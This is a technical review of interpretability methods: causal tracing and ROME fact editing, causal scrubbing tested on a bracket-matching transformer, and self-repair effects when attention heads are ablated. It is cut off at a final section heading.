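Three claims are easy to confuse here. The restoration claim is that copying in an activation from certain layers brings back the answer. The storage claim is that the weights of those layers hold the fact. The editing claim is that those layers are the best place to change it.

Meng and colleagues measured the effects of restoring activations and hypothesised that middle MLP layers store facts. Under this hypothesis, each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs stored properties of that subject. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

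The tracing results fit this hypothesis, but they also fit others. For example, the middle MLP layers might recognise that "Space" and "Needle" together name one landmark, while other parts of the model supply the city. In that case, restoring the MLP outputs after adding noise would also help the model produce the right city.

Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by editing. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the input to that matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value $v_*$ is a vector that, as the layer's output at that token, makes the model give the new answer. They find $v_*$ by optimisation and then change the matrix to

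$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ is computed from the keys that ordinary text produces and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the layer now outputs the chosen vector whenever it meets the subject. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time on a standard test.

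ROME's edits are impressive, but they are weak evidence of where a fact was stored. ROME optimises a chosen layer's output to produce the new answer. This could work at any layer whose output still influences the end of the prompt, whether or not that layer held the old fact.

### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the restoration results depend on the noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted each prompt either with noise, as Meng and colleagues had, or by replacing the subject with a similar one that had the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In both cases they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token.

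GPT-2 XL showed the clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects, whether measured by probability or logit difference. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects across different numbers of restored layers.

A swap removes only the information that distinguishes the two subjects. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark, so the measured effect of restoring an activation includes bringing that information back. This may explain part of the taller peak with noise.

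Zhang and Nanda suspect a further cause, that noise pushes the model off-distribution. Their evidence is from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the right name an average attention of 0.58. Replacing the repeated name with the other name keeps this pattern but reverses the names. Adding noise to the repeated name instead splits the attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

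An even split might only mean that the heads no longer receive the information about which name occurred twice, which the noise is meant to remove. In a more informative follow-up test, Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally pass this information to the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise must have damaged something besides the signal from those heads. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it doesn't show how much of the peak for facts is an artefact.

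How the answer was measured also changed which token looked important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the sum for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the last token has a smaller effect than the middle ones, although its special role is part of the storage hypothesis. Probability may exaggerate large effects because it doesn't rise evenly with the logits. If a model had only two words to choose from, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 would raise the probability of the right word from 2 to 12 per cent, and the same increase from −2 to 0 would raise it to 50 per cent.

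Zhang and Nanda also compared restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together with restoring each one alone and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak for groups of three, five and ten layers. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. Joint restoration keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, and a group of layers may do together what none of them does alone. A peak from a group is therefore evidence about the whole group and does not single out the layer at its centre.

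Zhang and Nanda recommend using swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists, and measuring logit difference rather than probability. They don't call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave the more concentrated result. In their own earlier checks, Meng and colleagues still found the site at the last subject token when they matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and when they corrupted the token after the subject. But all of these checks used noise, so they could not have shown that swaps give a different result.

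### Tracing effects and editing success

If a large tracing effect marks the place where a model stores a fact, and if the place of storage is the best place to edit, then edits should work better where the effect is larger. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at several layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layers. Their main measure of success is the rewrite score,

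$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editors usually target, but editing within that range still worked for them. In regressions by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

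Those last two figures are less damning than they look. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, no measurement could predict much about which ones will. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer fail.

Hase and colleagues got better evidence by testing three more editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left room for the tracing effect to explain more, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with noise on the subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second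 set of facts, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. They caution that all the facts were short English statements and that larger models might behave differently.

They explain the result by arguing that a strong enough edit at one layer can override the others, even if the edited layer is not among those that carry the original fact, because information about the subject builds up over many layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

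An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits the idea of overriding. The researchers used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, and converted the residual stream at each layer into a ranking of next words. Before the edit, a word connected with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, one would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single fact, but the edited model does not seem to recall the new birthplace the way it recalled the original.

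### Editing as a test of storage

The results of Hase and colleagues are strong evidence against the editing claim. They also count against the storage claim, but only if successful editing is evidence of where a fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it is.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and, as a control, applied the same procedure to 16 randomly chosen heads. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which most researchers would have taken as confirmation that the probes had found the right heads.

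But the fixed vectors were poor edits. Wang and Veitch next used training to find the best edit at a given set of heads. The best edit at the selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training the attention output weights in every layer did, and the best edit at the random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads and found five that each matched the full training, though the probes had not rated any of the five highly. Because five different heads worked, a successful edit at one head does not show that it is the only place where the model keeps truthfulness.

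Truthfulness is a broad tendency and the Space Needle's location is a single fact, so the result may not carry over in full. But the reasoning does apply to ROME, which also optimises its edit for the chosen location. ROME's success at editing a layer, whether in the middle or elsewhere, is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that facts reside in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues similarly hold that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token.

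### Locating and editing facts in 2026

Researchers can now choose where to edit more directly, by testing edits at each layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. A single fixed layer for all facts usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. Even on a set of biographical facts, where the fixed layer did worst, its rewrite accuracy was 0.826 for GPT-2 XL and 0.854 for Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.689 and 0.682 for layers chosen by causal tracing. The comparison favours the fixed layer somewhat, because Datta and colleagues picked it using the same test facts. They also report that layers picked on one set of facts generally work well on others.

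Papers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, traces six models and edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. It interprets one result as a sign of "highly localized factual storage", though it also says that the MLP weights do not store facts in isolation. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chooses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B based on a tracing experiment, but it also compares eight candidate blocks by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. That comparison tests the editing claim directly and would be just as informative without the trace.

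The restoration result has been replicated in new kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines four models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing again found an early site at the subject's last token, where the effect came mainly from MLP layers. Disabling MLP layers and a gradient-based method both identified the same region. This agreement is stronger evidence than another trace would be, because the other methods don't necessarily share the flaws of restoring activations after noise. In the 2022 study, a gradient method had given only scattered results.

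The site varies much more for individual facts than the averages suggest. When Benz and colleagues phrased the Eiffel Tower's location in three ways, tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Two phrasings for the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. They tried only a handful of prompts, chosen as illustrations, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a similar problem on the name-completion task. They computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and the effects varied widely between prompts of the same kind. A trace of one prompt is therefore a poor guide to where the model stores that fact, even if tracing does detect storage.

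The storage claim remains unsettled because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary model hold a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026), a paper on methods for making models forget, points out that comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. It also cites 2025 work by Lee and colleagues in which targeting the weights selected by localisation methods did not account for successful forgetting. *LACUNA* instead chooses which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data, so that researchers can check a method against a known location, much as Miller and colleagues checked circuits against a compiled program. Failing this test would be a strong reason to distrust a method's account of where any model stores its facts, but passing it would not prove that the method works on GPT-2 XL, because a model that has to keep a fact in assigned parameters may organise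 its knowledge differently from one trained freely.

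## Resampling tests of a bracket-matching transformer

An explanation of a whole mechanism combines claims about which components matter, what each one computes, and which earlier results it uses. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, introduced a way to test these claims together by resampling activations. The researchers tried it on a tiny transformer that checks whether a string of brackets balances. Their most complete explanation scored 72 per cent on their own scale, while a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 87 per cent.

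### How causal scrubbing works

To use the method, a researcher draws two graphs. One shows the network's actual computation. The other is much smaller and shows the proposed explanation, with each node standing for a simple feature of the input. The researcher then matches each node of the small graph to a part of the network.

In Redwood Research's example, the input is a list of three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether either result is true. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

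If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once:

1. Pick a reference input at random and keep its correct label for scoring.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component in the hypothesis, pick another random input that has the same value for the feature this component supposedly computes.
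3. Treat that new input as the reference for whatever feeds into the component, and repeat step 2 until the inputs are reached.
4. Wherever a component receives something that the hypothesis leaves out, supply the activation from a completely random input.
5. Run the network on this mixture and compute its loss on the reference label. Repeat many times and take the average.

For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one. A component that feeds several others can use a different input for each of them. The test of the final bracket hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

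Redwood Research chose resampling to test the claim that a component carries no relevant information about the particular input. Replacing its activations with zeros or means tests a slightly different network. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes a model that estimates some quantity and happens to guess higher when an irrelevant module is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, but improves the model on data where it guesses too low. A constant also removes variation that later computation may depend on. Resampling avoids these problems for a single activation, but it can still combine activations that never occur together.

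The researchers report the result as the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the unmodified model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly reassigned to other inputs. A share of 100 per cent means the replacements left the average loss unchanged.

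### The hypotheses about brackets

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), an earlier draft of the same work, describes the model as a three-layer transformer that reads up to 40 brackets. The model is right on 99.99 per cent of the random test strings, about 26 per cent of which are balanced.

A string of brackets is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so `()))` fails. The depth test requires that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left. The string `())(` passes the count test but fails the depth test, because nothing closes its last bracket.

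The researchers proposed that the model runs both tests. In their account, head 0.0 (the first head in the first layer) computes, at each position, the proportion of brackets from there to the end that are opening ones. The MLP layers turn these proportions into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count result to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 carries the depth result there. The researchers tested several versions of this account, some more detailed than others.

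| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Basic: heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count result, head 2.1 the depth result | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Improved: heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Improved, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0's output at the first bracket | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
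| The same, and head 0.0 writes the proportion along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Improved, and head 2.1 reads a separate depth result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate formula for head 0.0's proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Separate depth results, each built from three earlier layers resampled separately | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| Separate depth results, each built from the same three layers resampled together | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
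| Final: the one-direction account of head 0.0 plus the more accurate depth account | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The basic hypothesis leaves out the check on the first bracket, but the researchers could not have learned that from its 88 per cent result alone. They saw the improvement only because they had a better version to compare it with. The feature they had named agrees with the feature the heads use on most strings, so the method hardly penalises mistaking one for the other.

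As a control, they also replaced head 0.0's output with its output on a random string, along the routes where that output was supposed to matter. The share recovered fell from 88 to 84 per cent. They describe this as a significant drop, which supports the claim that head 0.0 matters there. But the drop was only four percentage points, so most of the 88 per cent did not depend on that claim.

The test of separate depth results is much stricter. Head 2.1 has to signal an unbalanced string if any position fails, so one misleading activation among as many as 40 can flip the answer. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Part of the problem was that head 0.0 also attends slightly to brackets before the current position. Allowing for this raised the share from 77 to 84 per cent.

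Another rise to 84 per cent was spurious. The researchers made their hypothesis about the separate depth results more specific by naming the three earlier layers that supply each one. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so they expected the score to fall, but it rose by seven points. Some strings that pass the depth test at a given position still produce an activation there that pushes head 2.1 towards "unbalanced". Drawing the parts of that activation from different strings weakened this effect. The more specific hypothesis also permits drawing all the parts from one string, which brings the score back to 77 per cent. The researchers concluded that the higher scores were not legitimate.

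### Worse than a constant guess

After publication, the researchers pointed out that their final explanation leaves the model with a higher loss than a constant guess. If a model always gives a 26 per cent probability that the string balances, its loss is

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

The final explanation's loss is 1.22. Five of the nine hypotheses in the table do worse than the constant, including every one that gives head 2.1 a separate result at each position.

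This is hard to see on the scale because its zero point is so low that almost any result looks good by comparison. Shuffling leaves the model as confident as before but wrong on 39 per cent of strings. The loss of 4.30 therefore averages about 11 per mistake, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix does warn that shuffling is worse than a calibrated guess with no information, and that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

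The comment about the constant guess gives the final result once as 80 per cent and once as 72. The published table supports 72, since (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30 is 0.72. The 80 is probably a mistake, as no hypothesis in the table has that score and Chan and colleagues had already given 72 per cent in the draft. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, because a score of 80 per cent would mean a loss of 0.86, which is also worse than the constant guess.

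The researchers still consider the result meaningful. Resampling preserves the variation in the activations, so the scrubbed model still makes very confident predictions, and each mistake adds heavily to its loss. They expect the model would do much better than a constant prediction if someone rescaled its outputs to suit its new error rate.

The accuracy figures partly support this. Always answering "unbalanced" is right 74 per cent of the time, while the scrubbed model is right 82 per cent of the time. Keeping only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers and assigning each a confidence of 82 per cent would give a loss of about 0.47, slightly better than 0.573. The final explanation therefore preserves some information about which strings balance. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the research, was unpersuaded and replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than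 a rock's without very extensive justification.

### False hypotheses with perfect scores

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on small programs they had written, so they knew the right explanation in advance. The method passed their first check, in which they tested 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program added four digits. Hypotheses equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

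Their next program took two digits from 1 to 9 and checked whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis was that it checked whether $x_0 > x_1$. These rules give the same answer for every pair of digits, so the scrubbed loss was zero. The hypothesis is correct about which function the program computes, but a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the program's steps. A commenter pointed out that even the match between the functions depends on the data. For $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, the first rule gives "false" and the second gives "true".

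In two further examples, the hypothesis was wrong about the function too. One program received two random bits and always returned the first. The correct answer was 1 if the bits differed and 0 if they matched, so the program was right half the time. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second bit. Scrubbing held the second bit fixed and randomised the first, which changed many answers but not the overall accuracy. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100 per cent recovered. Strictly, the share recovered is undefined, because the program does no better than shuffled outputs and the formula divides by zero.

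Their other example avoids that difficulty. The program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is either +1 or −1, but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces it at random, with these results:

- In half of the cases, the replacement equals the original and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1, which happens to cancel the program's mistake and makes the error 0.
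- In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error is 4.

The average error is 2, as before, and shuffled outputs have an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation and expect it more often when the model does badly on the task, because replacements then have more room to improve some answers. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Similarly, for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, overshoots on some prompts hid shortfalls on others.

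Scrubbing can also make a model score higher than it does unscrubbed. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, which scores 0. Its average score over both modes is 0.25.

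Suppose a researcher claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. When the reference is a hard input, scrubbing replaces it with any input that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the model's guess happens to equal the correct answer to the hard one. The scrubbed model then earns 10 points for an answer that the real model could not have worked out. Its average over both modes is about 2.6. A jump that large would look suspicious on its own, but in a bigger hypothesis, a smaller gain of the same kind could offset the damage from another false claim.

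### Refuting a hypothesis and confirming one

One of the method's developers replied to these examples by saying that causal scrubbing computes a prediction from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, making all the replacements it permits should leave the average loss unchanged. A false hypothesis can also lead to a true prediction, so passing the test doesn't confirm the hypothesis. The developer regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses without making this clearer.

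A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. It shows that at least one replacement the hypothesis treats as harmless hurts the model's performance, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated. It doesn't show which part is wrong, or whether the error is large. The separate depth results, for example, scored badly partly because small inaccuracies at many positions added up. If any shortfall counts as failure, every bracket hypothesis failed, since none reached 100 per cent. Redwood Research nevertheless accept hypotheses that fall somewhat short, and they acknowledge that this is inconsistent with a method that only permits replacements with exactly equal feature values.

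A high score rules out explanations whose permitted replacements would have raised the average loss on the same data. It does not show whether the component computes the named feature or a closely correlated one, which algorithm it uses, or whether gains and losses have cancelled out. Before accepting a high score, a researcher should compare it with the scores of a constant guess and a control, such as randomly replacing head 0.0's output.

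The developers also considered choosing the permitted replacements that make a hypothesis look worst. In the adding program, this could mean always replacing the last number with +1. The error would then be 4 when the original was −1 and 2 otherwise, averaging 3, and the false hypothesis would fail. Scheurer and colleagues agree that a worst-case test would avoid the cancellation in their examples, but suspect it would give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

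### Loss or distance from the original output

The method compares the original model's average loss with the scrubbed model's. Several commenters thought it should instead compare the two models' outputs on each input.

One of them imagined a network that has learned $\sin x$ and a researcher who tests it on unusual data where the correct answer is always 0. Scrubbing turns its output into $\cos x$. Over a full cycle, the squares of sine and cosine both average one half, so the loss is unchanged and the hypothesis scores 100 per cent. Comparing the outputs directly would have exposed the change, because the average squared distance between them is 1, twice the loss of either.

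The developers replied that the right measure depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If the question is why the network does so badly on this data, cosine does equally badly. A researcher who wants to explain why the network approximates a sine can measure the distance from the sine instead. The developers also objected that matching every output would mean explaining noise, since a randomly initialised network produces definite outputs but does nothing interesting to explain. Matching outputs wouldn't guarantee a complete explanation either, because the explanation could still miss parts of the network whose effects cancel out.

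Another commenter answered that apparent noise can matter on new data. A rule of thumb that fires on the test data without changing the average loss might be crucial on other data, and a leftover memorised response might do harm there. This is a strong objection because the developers say they want explanations partly to predict performance on new data.

The commenters have the better case when the claim is about mechanism. If a replacement changes the outputs on individual inputs, the part that was replaced influences the computation. Average loss is a reasonable measure for the narrower question of why a model performs as well as it does on one dataset.

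### Use since 2022

Redwood Research also tested explanations of induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The method showed that a popular explanation of how attention heads do this was too simple. In a two-layer attention-only language model, that explanation recovered only 35 per cent of the loss. Letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens and use information from additional routes raised the share to 86 per cent.

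Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He saw little follow-up by others. In his view, the method was moderately annoying to implement, it made explanations look bad, and people in the field weren't much concerned with checking whether explanations were faithful. He now recommends judging work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task.

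A reply to his review listed some later uses, nearly all on small models. For example, one researcher's own version of the test supported an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic. The method is hard to scale up because the number of paths to resample can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. It also can't test a claim if no other input in the data has the required feature value.

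*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) continues work on a closely related approach, presenting a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. In experiments from this line of work, researchers change a value in the proposed algorithm and the matching activation in the network, then check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, checks only that permitted replacements leave performance unchanged.

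## Ablations whose effects other components repair

Causal scrubbing replaces many activations at once, but researchers more often ablate one component at a time and measure how much the output changes. Concluding from a small change that the component does little can be a serious mistake, because other components may already do the same job, or may start doing it after the ablation.

Suppose a network computes $y = \max(a, b)$ from two components, $a$ and $b$, that both output 1. Setting just one of them to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to 0 brings $y$ to 0.

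### Removing a component and restoring it

In a second network, $y$ is the minimum instead of the maximum, so it is 1 only if both components output 1. The first network works like an OR gate and the second like an AND gate. A researcher can test either network by removing components from a clean run, where both output 1, or by restoring them in a corrupted run, where both output 0.

| Experiment | $\max(a, b)$ | $\min(a, b)$ |
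|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, $a$ removed | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, $a$ restored | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, both restored | 1 | 1 |

The rows for a single component show the asymmetry between noising and denoising that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. They expect transformers to have AND structures where a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where components work in parallel.

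They illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. But in a run on random words, restoring the head alone doesn't produce "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation reflects both words. A researcher who only restored components would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

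If patching a component leaves the output unchanged, this shows at most that the relevant information was *also* encoded elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these methods for non-experts, describes copying an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum, and states that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". But suppose two components each encode the landmark, and the model switches its answer from "Rome" to "Paris" only when both indicate the Eiffel Tower. Patching either one alone would leave the answer at "Rome", even though the patched component encodes the landmark.

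### How much later layers make up for

In the OR network, both components are active from the start. In real networks, one component sometimes becomes active only after another is ablated. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup heads become active when a researcher ablates the name movers. Self-repair is the general term for later components compensating for an ablated one.

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when later layers recompute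 their outputs after the ablation.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also removes input that later layers depend on. In the examples shown, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer add more to the answer's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, reduced it less after the ablation.

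These responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer that adds 1 to the logit would therefore show a total effect of only about 0.3. The paper also reports a figure of 92 per cent for layer 23, but this is the share of variance explained, which measures how predictable the response was across prompts, not how much of the logit it restored.

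Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is partial, because 30 per cent of a large effect is usually still visible. Partial repair can still make ablation rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one head adds 1 to the logit and later components restore 70 per cent of it when the head is ablated, while a second head adds 0.4 and gets no repair. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 0.3, so the second head ranks higher.

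### Single heads and the normalisation step

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore resample-ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

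Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2 per cent of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. An average of 70 per cent therefore can't be used to correct the result for a particular prompt.

Some of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model turns it into logits. It divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that favours the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing but LayerNorm after it,

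$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, though no other head or neuron has changed its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

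LayerNorm's share of the total self-repair is hard to determine. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, after capping each token's value between 0 and 100 per cent. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to around 30 per cent of the self-repair. If a head adds 1 to the logit and self-repair restores 0.6 after ablation, LayerNorm contributes about 0.3 on the first reading and up to about 0.18 on the second. They treat the estimate as a sign that the effect exists and don't claim that it is precise.

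By their definition, the rest comes from later attention heads and MLP layers, but they don't give a percentage for that share. They found that in over 40 per cent of cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect. Many such neurons normally lower the correct token's logit in response to the head, and they lower it less once the head's output is gone. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so a researcher can't find them once and then correct for them everywhere.

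### Normal working or a product of the ablation

Zero ablation of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping, and only LayerNorm could have caused that. LayerNorm rescales any residual stream, so this part of the repair is a side effect of changing the stream's length. The result made Rushing and Nanda doubt their initial assumption that models repair themselves on purpose. They suspect that other cases will also turn out to be uninteresting consequences of pushing a model off-distribution.

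It is also unclear why training would produce a real repair mechanism, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still contribute in models that use it. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss.

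Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, several heads can perform the same task. The first head whose input shows that the task hasn't been done performs it, and its output keeps later heads from repeating it. Backup would then result from how the model normally divides tasks among heads.

Some evidence supports this hypothesis. On more general text, the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also begin copying when a researcher gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, adding three times a head's output to its input reduced how much that head added to the right token. Against the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda mention that other components don't seem to repair the ablation of heads with simpler jobs, such as attending to the previous token, though they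 call this anecdotal.

Most plausibly, LayerNorm's share of the repair is a product of the ablation, while the backup heads' share relies on an ability to copy names that the intact model already has. On the name-completion prompts, though, the heads use that ability mainly after the ablation. A small drop in performance therefore supports the claim that the model can do the task without the component, but not the claim that the component does little in the intact model.

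### Redundant causes and broken chains

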